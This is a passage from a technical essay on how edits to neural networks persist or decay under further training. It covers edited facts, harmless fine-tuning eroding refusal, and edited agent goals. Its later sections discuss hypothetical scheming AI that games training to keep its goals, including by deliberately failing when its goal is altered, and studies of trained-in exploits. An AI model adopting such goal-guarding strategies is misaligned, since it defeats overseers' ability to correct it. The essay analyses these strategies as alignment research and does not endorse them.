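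Some probes are less sensitive to rotation. In Braun and colleagues' linear networks, the random walk rotated the hidden activity of the smallest-weight solutions but left the similarities between inputs unchanged. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes that describe each input by its similarity to a set of reference points. After further refusal training of a Qwen2.5 7B model, standard probes lost 8.1 points in one case, while the reference-based probes lost 0.1 to 1.2 points on average across the updates.

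These experiments tested probes, but the geometry suggests that outdated steering directions could cause more trouble. If the relevant direction has rotated by 35 degrees, a steering vector along the old direction still has a component along the new one with 82% of its length. It also has a perpendicular component with 57% of its length, which could have unintended effects.

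## Estimating interference through shared weights

Training on unrelated data can damage a change that the data never tests, because the changed behaviour shares weights with other behaviours. Suppose someone raises w₁ in the toy network from 1 to 1.2, so that the output for x = 1 becomes −2.4 instead of −2, and then trains the network only on x = −1. The hidden unit is off for that example, so w₁ gets no gradient and the output is just b₂. Since b₂ starts at 1 and the correct answer is 0, training lowers b₂ toward zero. With η = 0.05, b₂ falls to 0.1 after 45 steps, which moves the output for x = 1 from the intended −2.4 to −3.3, even though w₁ is still 1.2.

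Interference can also affect a change by altering its inputs. Suppose an earlier weight, a, multiplies x before it reaches the hidden unit, and other parts of the network also use a. If training lowers a from 1 to 0.5 because of those other parts, the output for x = 1 is −1.2 in the edited network and −1 in the unedited one. The edit now shifts the output by 0.2 instead of 0.4. ROME's edits are vulnerable to this because the model retrieves them using a key, the subject's pattern of activity. In the simplest kind of lookup table, rotating the key by 60 degrees halves the edit's effect.

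Some interference pushes the edited weights themselves back toward their old values. The opposing alignment c measures this kind of interference. In the running example, a sustained c of 0.001 removes 30% of the change in 10,000 steps, about as much as weight decay does, and a sustained c of 0.01 removes it ten times as fast.

A loss that opposes the change pushes less as the change shrinks, but interference needn't weaken, because it isn't a response to the change. If c stayed at 0.01 for all 10,000 steps, the weights would overshoot their old values by twice the size of the edit. c can also be negative, in which case interference accidentally strengthens the change.

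Subtracting the alignment of an unedited copy helps to detect a push against the change, but it would hide any interference that moves both copies alike. Also, c measures only movement along the change. In the example with b₂, c would be zero throughout, so a low c doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will last.

An engineer can calculate weight decay from the training settings, but not c, which depends on what the new data make the network do. The best available guide to c is what has happened to other changes. Interference is probably the main reason models forgot test questions even without weight decay, and edited facts provide a more controlled case.

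### Edited facts

In *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, an earlier version of *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used two methods to edit facts into several models, then fine-tuned the models on 170,000 commonsense questions. MEMIT extends ROME to write many facts at once, spreading the changes over several layers. AlphaEdit does the same but restricts the edit to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. If K is a matrix of keys for facts the model already stores, AlphaEdit chooses a change Δ for which ΔK = 0, so looking up any of those facts gives the same result as before.

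The table shows success rates for 100 edits from the zsRE question set, where an edit counts as successful only if the model produces the new answer itself.

| Model and editing method | Unedited | Edited | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 45.6% | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 45.6% | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 23.5% | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
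| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 23.5% | 99.3% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 32.8% | 80.0% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 32.8% | 97.2% | 67.8% | 18.0% |

The losses in Llama 2 are larger than they look, because the model already scored 45.6% before editing, and an unedited copy scored 46.9% after LoRA. Relative to those baselines, MEMIT's edits kept about 73% of their gain and AlphaEdit's only 23%.

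AlphaEdit did worse even though it is the more careful method. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* explains that nothing protects the space where AlphaEdit puts its edits. The restriction applies only when the facts are written, and later training can change the weights in any direction. No existing knowledge depends on the directions AlphaEdit uses, so no gradient restores them after damage.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Changes along a direction that no data use should have no effect, like changes to the weights leading out of the corner pixel in the digit classifier. AlphaEdit's edits would degrade only if the commonsense questions produced activity in directions where the old facts produced none, which the study doesn't measure.

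The LoRA results are the clearest evidence of interference in the study, because LoRA freezes the original weights. The edit therefore stays in them unchanged, and neither weight decay nor drift can wear it down there. Decay acts only on the small added matrices, and shrinking those brings the model back toward its edited state. All of the damage must have come from what the added matrices learned. (Some of the commonsense questions may have opposed particular edits directly, since Cheng and colleagues don't report filtering them.)

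Full fine-tuning allows decay and drift, but decay was too slow to matter. The runs lasted roughly 5,300 to 8,000 steps at learning rates of up to 0.00005, so even with λ = 0.1, decay would have removed at most 4% of an edit.

Full fine-tuning hardly affected GPT-J's edits. With 1,000 MEMIT edits, the success rate only fell from 99.1% to 98.7%. Unedited GPT-J learned less from full fine-tuning than from LoRA, averaging 37% on the new tasks compared with 64%, so GPT-J may have kept its edits because it changed less. But Llama 2 also learned less from full fine-tuning (55% compared with 80%), and it lost almost all its edits. Its score on facts near the 100 MEMIT edits also fell, from 31.7% to 14.6%, so the damage was not specific to the edits.

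The number of edits matters too. When Cheng and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J instead of 100, LoRA reduced MEMIT's success rate from about 97% to 67% and AlphaEdit's from 90% to 50%. More edits probably share more weights with one another and with everything else the model has learned, so each update can disturb more of them.

### Where the damage enters

Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Wen and Zhang removed related material from the fine-tuning data, which makes direct opposition less likely in their experiment. They wrote 50 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time for most methods, and compared them with 100 facts the model had already learned. They then fine-tuned the model on one of four kinds of data: web text, simple factual statements, film reviews to classify, or instructions with answers.

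How well an edit lasted depended on the combination of editing method and training data. ROME and MEMIT edits lasted worst on three of the four tasks. On the factual statements, which had the same format as the edits, ROME edits lasted best. Wen and Zhang suspect that ROME ties a fact to one way of phrasing it, so training on differently written text disturbs it. MALMEN, which uses a second network to calculate the edit, produced edits that lasted about as well as the original knowledge on every task except the factual statements.

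ROME's edits were much less stable than the model's original facts, even though the model initially assigned the edits a probability above 99% and the original facts only about 60%. The original knowledge came from many differently worded texts and is probably spread over many layers, while an edit usually comes from one phrasing and is stored in one layer or a few.

To find out where training damages edits, Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 of the model's 48 layers and then trained only the later layers. The more early layers they froze, the more edits survived. When they trained only the layers after layer 40, edited facts lasted as well as original ones. Freezing the early layers protects both the edited weights and their inputs, so only changes in later layers can still disrupt the edited facts.

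They also put edits in layer 10 and trained a window of five layers at a time. The edits were damaged most when the window was centred on layer 10, which suggests that overwriting the edited layer did more damage than shifting its inputs. Less training doesn't explain the extra survival, because each run continued until the model reached the same loss, and runs with more frozen layers took longer.

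A result from Cheng and colleagues seems to contradict this. They fine-tuned only the unedited layers of Llama 2, using DoRA, a variant of LoRA, and 72% of 100 AlphaEdit edits succeeded afterward. They report 98% for fine-tuning every layer, so leaving the edited layers alone appears to have made the edits much less likely to survive.

That comparison looks like a mistake. In the paper's full results, 98% is the figure for GPT-2 XL, as are the two other scores beside it, and the figure for Llama 2 is 61%. If 61% is the right comparison, sparing the edited layers helped a little, both here and with 1,000 edits (60% compared with 57%). The full results have other apparent copying errors. For example, for 100 zsRE edits in both Llama 2 and GPT-J, AlphaEdit's three scores are identical to two decimal places before and after DoRA. It is safer to trust the study's broad pattern than any single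 entry.

A smaller version of the odd result remains in GPT-J, where the figures do match. The success rate of 100 MEMIT edits fell from 99.1% to 89.9% when Cheng and colleagues trained every layer, to 86.4% when they trained only the unedited layers, and to 95.8% when they trained only the edited ones. Most of the damage therefore came from outside the edited layers. The difference between 89.9% and 86.4% is only a few facts, but freezing the edited layers doesn't make an edit safe. An engineer who wants to protect an edit by freezing also has to consider the layers that feed into the edited ones.

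### What lost edits turn into

Fine-tuning usually doesn't return an edited model to its old answer, so in most cases it isn't simply undoing the edit. In one example, Wen and Zhang edited GPT-2 XL to name Apple instead of Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. The table shows the model's answers as they then fine-tuned it on web text.

| Passes through the data | Most likely answer | Probability of "Apple" |
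|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Apple (99.2%) | 99.2% |
| 0.4 | Apple (29.7%) | 29.7% |
| 0.8 | Intel (18.3%) | 12.6% |
| 1.2 | Intel (17.0%) | 4.9% |
| 2 | Intel (24.7%) | Below 8% |

"Microsoft" never returned to the top three. Across all 50 edits, the model typically replaced the edited answer with something of the same kind, such as another company or country, and rarely gave the original answer. Cheng and colleagues found similar cases, including a model that originally placed one person's job in Paris, then in Philadelphia after editing and in London after fine-tuning. Other edits did revert, such as one that had changed an Indian television programme's country of origin to Poland. The edits that survived tended to have common words as answers, like "English" or "piano", although this pattern comes from examples the researchers picked by hand.

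The replacement answers are evidence about the cause. If the loss had opposed "Apple" by favouring "Microsoft", then "Microsoft" would have come back. Instead, the weights seem to have moved in a way that stopped the edit from working without reversing it. Such movement contributes little to c.

The speed also rules out weight decay and drift, which act more slowly. With 60,000 texts in batches of 256, 0.4 of a pass is about 94 steps. At Wen and Zhang's settings (η = 0.00005, λ = 0.01), weight decay would have removed 0.005% of the edit in that time, and drift would have moved a typical weight by about 0.0005. Interference can also help an edit. Some edits that had failed at first succeeded after fine-tuning. For example, a model edited to give an actress's mother tongue as English answered "United States" before fine-tuning and "English" after it.

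### Why harmless data can weaken refusal

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples, going through the set five times in batches of 20. Refusal collapsed within those 25 steps.

Random movement of the weights can't explain this, so something must push them in the directions that affect refusal. If refusal depends on d directions in the space of a model's n weights, a random update has on average d/n of its squared length in those directions. For 100 directions in a model with 8 billion weights, that is about one part in 80 million.

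One possibility is that the harmless examples oppose refusal directly. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that refusal can collapse even if the examples don't push against it at the start. Their account uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to a small movement of the weights in each direction. They assume that the original model already gives the right responses to harmful requests, and they define harm as the drop in the average log-probability of those responses. The argument requires three conditions:

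1. Refusal is sensitive to movement in only a few directions, and very sensitive in those.
2. The gradient of the fine-tuning loss starts out almost at right angles to those directions.
3. The loss is curved in such a way that following the gradient turns it toward them.

The third condition does the work. Let g be the gradient at the start, H the matrix of curvatures, and t the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For small t, plain gradient descent moves the weights by approximately

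−tg + (t²/2)Hg.

The second condition means that the first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions. The second term can have a large one because H mixes directions together, so movement into the sensitive directions grows as t². The original model is at the best point for refusal, where small steps do little harm at first, so harm grows as the square of that movement. Harm therefore grows as t⁴, and doubling the length of training should multiply it by 16.

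This is a change that is flat only at the start, so c would rise from zero during the run.

A loss with two weights shows the mechanism. Let u be a weight that the new task uses, let s be a weight that refusal is sensitive to, and let the fine-tuning loss be

L = −u + kus,

where k is the strength of the coupling between them. Both weights start at zero. The slope in u is −1 + ks, which is −1 at the start, so u grows at a steady rate and is about t. The slope in s is ku, which is zero at the start but increases along with u. Adding up these growing pushes gives s ≈ −kt²/2. If the harm to refusal is ½s², it is

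k²t⁴/8.

With k = 0.1 and η = 0.01, s is about −0.05 after 100 steps and the harm is 0.00125. After 200 steps, s is about −0.2 and the harm is 16 times as large, at 0.02. The loss has no term for refusal, so refusal gets worse only because changing s helps reduce the loss once u has moved.

### Is the collapse inevitable?

The theorem by Springer and colleagues holds only up to some small t₀, whose size it doesn't give, and what happens afterward depends on the rest of the loss function. That result is much narrower than their claim that losing alignment under these conditions is structurally inevitable.

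A small addition to the example makes this clear. Suppose the loss is

L = ½(u − 1)² + kus + ½s².

At the starting point, this loss has the same gradient as before and the same coupling between u and s, so it meets the same three conditions and the harm at first grows as t⁴. But the task is now finished when u is near 1, and large values of s increase the loss. With k = 0.1, training settles at u ≈ 1.01 and s ≈ −0.101, where the harm is about 0.005, and stays there. The conditions at the start don't determine whether a real model's harm levels off at a trivial amount or a disastrous one, which is what an engineer would want to know.

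The law may not hold at the start either. The second condition allows a small initial slope, ε, in the sensitive directions. If the strength of the third condition is γ, ε causes more movement than curvature does until t reaches roughly 2ε/γ. The fourth power can therefore appear only between that point and t₀, an interval that may not exist.

The printed proof also has a gap. It bounds the harm from below by a term in t⁴ minus an error that could be as large as some multiple of t³. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴ (at t = 0.1, 0.001 versus 0.0001), so the bound can be negative, in which case it doesn't guarantee any harm. The two-weight example shows that fourth-power growth is possible, but the printed proof doesn't establish it in general, though a more careful argument might.

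The theorem describes plain gradient descent, but most fine-tuning uses Adam. In the first two-weight loss, without noise, Adam would move s by about η per step once its slope was nonzero, so s would grow in proportion to t and the harm in proportion to t². If noise between batches were much larger than the slope in s, Adam's average step would be proportional to the slope, and the harm would again grow as t⁴. The exponent therefore depends on the optimizer and the noise as well as the geometry.

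### What the experiments measure

Springer and colleagues did not measure the exponent. Doing so would require recording the harm at several points during a run and checking whether it grows 16-fold when the number of steps doubles, but they measured each model's harmfulness only before and after fine-tuning. They also did not measure γ, which they say still requires too much computation.

They did test the first condition. They took gradients on 100 safe responses, used random compression to reduce them to 4,096 dimensions for each weight matrix, and found that a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. Some of this concentration is automatic, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 directions with any sensitivity. Guo and colleagues provide a better comparison, using 100 examples each for refusal and for science questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most sensitive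 direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusal and 27% for science questions. Refusal therefore seems to depend on fewer directions than ordinary knowledge does.

Springer and colleagues also calculated an overlap score, which measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights in the sensitive directions. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had another model rate the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

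| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 instructions selected to do damage | 3.68 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
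| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was generally higher for the more damaging datasets, but it did not identify the instructions that earlier researchers had selected to do damage. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to damage. Because the score is calculated from the weight changes in a finished run, an engineer can use it as a warning before a safety test but not before training.

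The paper concludes that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. But two of the LoRA runs on Llama didn't raise the rating, which was 1.11 before and 1.10 after. The same 100 maths problems did serious damage to Qwen and very little to Llama. The theory could explain this difference if the coupling were stronger in Qwen, but it couldn't have predicted the difference without a measurement of γ.

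Sudden collapse isn't good evidence for the fourth power either. Springer and colleagues point out that refusal often fails abruptly, which fits t⁴, since it stays small for a while and then climbs steeply. But a steady decline could also look abrupt in the answers, because a model switches from refusing to complying when complying becomes more probable than refusing.

### Do the examples have to oppose refusal?

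Some earlier research attributed the collapse to gradient conflict, in which a few harmless-looking examples have gradients that point against refusal. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 examples with the least conflict from a large set of harmless instructions. They ranked the examples once by comparing each one's gradient with the gradient from openly harmful answers, and once by following a published method for finding unusual examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded against three versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

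| Version | Before | 100 random examples | Least conflict, first ranking | Least conflict, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing examples by the first ranking avoided 14% to 35% of the rise, depending on the version. Conflict therefore seems to make the collapse worse, but more than half of harmful requests still succeeded in every case. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict isn't necessary for the collapse.

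That may be too strong. The examples with the least conflict in a dataset can still have some, and Adam can amplify a small but consistent gradient. Still, the result shows that removing the worst examples won't preserve refusal. It also fits Springer and colleagues' theory quite well, since both rankings use gradients from before the run and would miss a conflict that develops during it.

The two papers differ more about where the weakness lies. Springer and colleagues assume that refusal is very sensitive to small movements in the aligned model. Guo and colleagues measured this sensitivity and found that extra safety training had reduced it about a hundredfold across most layers. It returned after 25 steps of harmless fine-tuning, mainly in the last layers. In one matrix of the final layer, refusal became 11.2 times as sensitive, compared with 1.2 times for science questions.

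Guo and colleagues argue that the model still recognises harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. When they decoded the activity after each layer into words, the signal for refusing still grew through the middle and late layers of the fine-tuned model, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0%, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had erased all of the model's information about harmful requests.

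The increase in sensitivity could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. The measurement uses gradients on refusals, which are small when a model assigns high probability to refusing. If the probability it assigns to a word falls from 99% to 90%, the gradient for that word's score grows tenfold, and a measure based on squared gradients grows a hundredfold. Safety training would therefore lower this measure and a loss of refusal behavior would raise it, whatever the mechanism.

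Another experiment copied activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the point where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's activity restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing, which is close to what we should expect because the model calculates its next word almost directly from that activity. Copying earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it means later layers could still turn the model toward complying. This is some evidence that at least part of the damage is in the later layers, though those layers could still use the fine-tuned model's activity for the request itself, which the copying left unchanged.

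Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, also fell. The released Llama model dropped from 69% to 55% after the same 25 steps, and to 28% after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5 7B dropped less, from 74% to 70% and then to 51%. Some of Llama's loss of refusal may therefore reflect general damage from aggressive training rather than a special fragility of refusal.

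The collapse also didn't keep growing. In the released Llama model, harmful requests succeeded 75% of the time after 100 examples and 71% after 5,000. Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, this doesn't directly test the fourth-power law, but it does mean nobody can extrapolate the law from the first few steps to a whole run. With LoRA, the success rate rose more slowly, from 2% after 100 examples to 45% after 5,000, so an engineer who tested only after 100 examples would have concluded that refusal was safe.

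Neither paper tracks the opposing alignment during training, so it remains unclear whether refusal in these models is a penalized change or one that is flat only at the start. If c were clearly positive from the first step, that would mean the harmless examples oppose refusal directly. If c instead began near zero and rose as the model learned the new task, that would be much better evidence for the curvature mechanism than the collapse is.

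## Applying the method to an edited goal

An edit to an agent's goal can be penalized or unrewarded, depending on whether the old and new goals lead to different behaviour on the training tasks. Evan Hubinger describes an example in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. Researchers trained an agent on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin. As long as the coin stays there, swapping one goal for the other doesn't affect the score. If the coin is somewhere else, an agent that only goes right scores worse than one that tries to get the coin.

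### Red keys and blue keys

We can work through both cases with a simple invented agent. Each level has two corridors, and the agent scores 1 if it takes the one with the red key and 0 otherwise. Its goal consists of two weights, r for red keys and b for blue ones. The agent adds up the weights of the keys in each corridor and takes the corridor with the higher total with probability 1/(1 + e^(−D)), where D is the difference between the totals. At first r is 2 and b is 0, and then an engineer swaps the two values.

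Suppose both keys always lie in the same corridor. That corridor's total is 2 before and after the swap, so the agent takes it 88% of the time either way, and the edit is unrewarded. Further training raises r and b equally, so their difference stays at 2. If the keys later appear in separate corridors, the agent will still choose the blue key 88% of the time.

Now suppose the training levels put the keys in separate corridors. The edited agent gets the red key only 12% of the time, so the edit is penalized. With plain gradient steps on the expected score and η = 0.01, the agent becomes indifferent between the colours after about 560 steps and returns to its old preference after about 560 more. If only 2% of the levels separate the keys, it takes about 28,000 steps to become indifferent.

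These times depend on the training method. Reinforcement learning (RL) reinforces whatever the agent tries that scores well, so an agent that almost never tries the red key gets almost no evidence that the red key scores better. If the engineer had set b to 8 instead of 2, the agent would try the red key about once in 3,000 levels, and RL with plain gradient steps would take about 150,000 steps to make it indifferent. Supervised fine-tuning, which shows the agent the correct corridor, would take about 450 steps. A penalized goal can last a long time under RL if it is strong enough to keep the agent from trying the alternative.

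### Changing what a trained agent pursues

Real agents may not have such a tidy pair of weights. A researcher trained a transformer with about 5 million weights to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft that rewards achievements such as gathering resources and crafting tools. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on other rewards, including a reward only for killing cows, and then transplanted between 500 and 50,000 of the fine-tuned weights (at most 1% of the total) into the original agent. The edited agent did as well on the new reward as the fine-tuned copy.

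The researcher measured the altered agents over 1,000 episodes under each reward but didn't train them further, so the experiment didn't test whether the edits would survive training. Resuming normal training would probably have penalized the cow-hunting edit, because the ordinary game rewards an achievement only the first time, and an agent that keeps hunting cows has less time for other achievements.

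The experiment suggests that the agent had reflexes tied to particular goals rather than a planner that an engineer could redirect. Simple classifiers identified the agent's current goal from its internal activity no better than classifiers given only the contents of the game screen. Each new goal also had its own set of weights, and the researcher found no common slot that could hold any goal. This is one small agent, but several arguments below depend on whether a goal can be separated from the skills that serve it.

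### Goals that no longer affect the score

The most debated unrewarded goal belongs to a hypothetical system that behaves well in training to avoid being modified. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Carlsmith calls this strategy a form of training-gaming and asks whether it would protect the goal.

According to what Carlsmith calls the crystallization hypothesis, the goal basically stops changing once the system starts training-gaming. The system's skills are already aimed in the best direction for earning reward, so training can only improve the skills. In his talk, Hubinger reasons similarly that a well-aligned system is at a stable equilibrium once no change to its goal would improve performance.

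But there are two kinds of equilibrium. If every alternative goal scored worse, training would push the goal back whenever something disturbed it. If many alternatives score equally well, training neither pushes the goal away nor holds it in place. The second case applies to the key agent when the keys lie together, since any r and b that add up to 2 give the same score. The goal then crystallizes only if drift, interference and weight decay are all negligible.

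It also requires the goal to depend on the system's history. Hubinger distinguishes a high path-dependence world, in which similar training runs can end in very different models, from a low path-dependence world, in which they converge on essentially the same simple solution. An edited goal could last in the first but would eventually disappear in the second unless it is the one training converges on. Hubinger cited evidence for both, including copies of a language model that generalized differently after fine-tuning on the same data, and leaned slightly toward low path dependence. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* gives a reason to expect some path dependence in RL. Reward generally doesn't depend on a model's internals, so the kind of reasoning that ends up producing a behaviour may depend on which kinds the model started with.

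Carlsmith reports Katja Grace's objection that the content of such a goal can "float around". A system that performs well in training so that it can later make paperclips would perform just as well if its goal were to make staples. The score doesn't prevent training from changing one goal into the other, as long as the new goal still motivates good performance.

If random drift is the only force, it might be more likely to blur the goal than to replace it with another coherent one. Turning paperclips into staples presumably takes a coordinated change in a particular direction, and drift along any one direction is small compared with an edit spread over many weights. In the key agent, levels with both keys together can't make the preference drift at all, because every example pushes r and b equally. The closest evidence for floating is the code model in which the neurons responding to Python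 keywords kept changing while the loss on Python's grammar stayed level. But the loss still depended on that grammar, so training could correct any drift that damaged it, which it couldn't do for a goal that never affects the loss.

Grace's objection also weakens the case for the strategy itself, because a system that expects its paperclip goal to become a staple goal anyway has less reason to behave well to protect that goal. Carlsmith guesses that such a system wouldn't bother with training-gaming at all.

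Carlsmith has doubts about crystallization because goals and skills may be too entangled for training to improve one without affecting the other. In one thought experiment, an altruist agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in exchange for billions of dollars to give away. A machine adjusts the altruist's brain throughout, reinforcing whatever led to better stacking. If crystallization is right, trying hard to stack well should protect the altruism. Carlsmith thinks the altruist would more plausibly come to love good brick-stacking and feel revulsion at badly stacked bricks, because the habits of attention that make someone good at a task are also part of what that person cares about.

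This is interference, and it should move the goal toward whatever the training tasks reward. How far the goal would move is unclear. Carlsmith suspects it would move a long way if training corrects even small inefficiencies, but can also imagine an animal-rights activist who works in a factory farm for decades, becomes less sensitive to the animals there and still donates the earnings as planned. The Craftax agent's goal-specific reflexes fit the entangled picture better than that of a separate goal slot.

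Some apparent entanglement may be a hidden penalty. Carlsmith points out that a system that spends effort thinking about its training and checking whether this is a good moment to misbehave has less left for the task. If that lowers its score even slightly, training penalizes the goal. A system could also try to make every alternative goal score worse, for example by deliberately failing whenever it detects that its goal has changed. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard, partly because the system would have to respond to the tiny changes that a single training step makes.

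A fourth view is that weight decay tends to simplify a model's goal. Its proponents reason that decay should simplify anything it can without raising the training loss, much as it removes memorised answers during grokking. They expect this to affect good goals as well as bad ones, so even a perfectly aligned system could shift toward a simple proxy for what its trainers wanted.

The key agent example partly supports this. When the keys are together, training keeps r + b at about 2 while decay shrinks the difference between r and b. The sum of their squares is 4 when b is 2 and r is 0, and it falls to 2 when both are 1, at which point the agent seeks keys of any colour. That goal is arguably simpler, but it is neither the old one nor the new one. If the agent's vision gave blue keys twice as strong a signal as red ones, though, decay would leave blue contributing four times as much as red,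 as with the two unequal inputs in the earlier weight-decay example. Decay favours goals that a network can represent with small weights using the features it already has, and these may not be the simplest to describe.

The pull is also slow. At the running example's settings, decay would lower the agent's preference for blue keys from 88% to 81% in 10,000 steps, and it would have almost no effect in a short fine-tuning run. In the grokking experiments, researchers could compare the weights that the two solutions needed, but nobody has made that comparison for two goals in a language model. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) develops a Bayesian theory of learning in RL agents. The theory might eventually make the comparison possible, but the paper leaves open how it relates to what SGD does.

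The table applies the four views to the blue-key edit if a larger network learned from levels that keep the keys together.

| View | Force | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Crystallization | None | The preference for blue stays as it was |
| Floating | Random drift | The preference wanders, differently in each run |
| Entanglement | Interference | The preference shifts in a way that depends on what the levels teach |
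| Simplification | Weight decay | The preference shifts at a rate set by ηλ, toward whatever needs the smallest weights |

### Training that doesn't distinguish two motives

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran an experiment much like the one with the keys, using language models with up to 110 billion weights. The models had to assign crews to trading runs in an invented world. They first trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another copy on documents about dispatchers who minimise cost. Developers call this stage, between pretraining and fine-tuning, midtraining. Baines and colleagues then fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the price always favoured the same crew.

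When they tested the models on assignments where the two motives conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The difference between the copies had survived fine-tuning that favoured neither motive. But when 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) favoured the opposite motive, the first copy followed the charter only 13% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

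These are the two classes of goal edit, and they differ by 164 examples. So few were enough because the other 98% didn't favor either motive, and so did nothing to preserve the original one. Adam also increases the effect of rare conflicting examples, and nearly half of all batches of 32 would contain at least one.

The 90% doesn't show how much of the original motive had already been lost, because there is no earlier measurement to compare it with. The task fine-tuning also used LoRA, so weight decay and drift couldn't erode the change in the original weights at that stage. The experiment tests how well the motive resists interference over a short run.

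After the conflicting examples reversed its choices, the charter copy still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. An engineer who checked an edited goal only by asking the model about it would have missed the reversal.

The result also depended on the training method. In a 26-billion-weight version of Gemma 4, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, but by only 8% after RL on ambiguous assignments without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it often used ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting it, to narrow the options, but then chose the cheapest crew.

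One possible explanation is that the ambiguous assignments weren't quite neutral. Both rules give the same answer if the model applies them perfectly, but finding the lowest price is easier than working through several charter clauses in order. A model that makes mistakes with the charter would earn more reward by looking at the price, so RL would slightly penalize the charter motive. Pretraining may also have favored the profit motive.

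*Suppression hierarchy* also found that the training method matters. Researchers had trained an exploit into models and then partly suppressed it. Later supervised training on ordinary capabilities lowered the remaining exploit rate by an average of 36 percentage points. RL that rewarded only outcomes lowered it by 6 points on data from other domains and by about zero on data from the same domain. Supervised examples specify every word of an answer, so training on them can counter an exploit even when it doesn't affect the outcome score.

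### Values in ordinary training pipelines

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) comes closest to testing an unrewarded change to values in a developer's normal training process. The researchers took a model similar to o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on 230,000 about AIs that misbehave. They then put both copies, and a third trained on neither set, through fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

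At the end, the copies still differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. The good-behaviour and misbehaviour copies scored about the same on all but two of the more realistic chat tests, and the misbehaviour copy did better on one of those two. The three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly in tests where the models acted as agents.

Some of this apparent erosion is probably real, but the documents may never have had much influence on situations so unlike the ones they described. The later training also affected the behaviour in question, since scores on every chat test except the one for blackmail improved during RL. Training that moves all the copies in the same direction can hide a difference between them, especially if scores are already near the top of the scale.

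Anthropic also measured whether a change survived, but the change was one that training favoured. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how its models should behave. In one experiment, a large set of these documents, emphasising stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate at which a model chose blackmail from 65% to 19%. The researchers then continued training four versions of a small Claude model with RL, three of which had already trained on constitutional documents. A shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, reports that the versions that started more aligned kept their lead.

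The researchers chose RL tasks that targeted harmlessness because they thought these were the most likely to reduce misbehaviour further. The RL therefore pushed all four versions in the same direction as the documents. The result is useful to developers planning that sequence of training, but it can't establish what happens to values that later training doesn't target.

*Model spec midtraining* has a similar limitation. Two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if earlier documents explained the fine-tuned behaviour differently. Anthropic found that the documents still reduced misbehaviour when the later alignment fine-tuning grew from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. That fine-tuning also taught good behaviour, so it may have reinforced the values in the documents.

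Other evidence suggests that values often last when later data contain little about them. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers in which one is better. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that the values a model acquired during supervised fine-tuning hardly changed during preference training on widely used datasets. In those datasets, the better and worse answers express similar values. When the two answers expressed clearly different values, preference training could shift the model's values substantially. The first kind of data is like key levels that keep the colours together, and the second is like levels that separate them.

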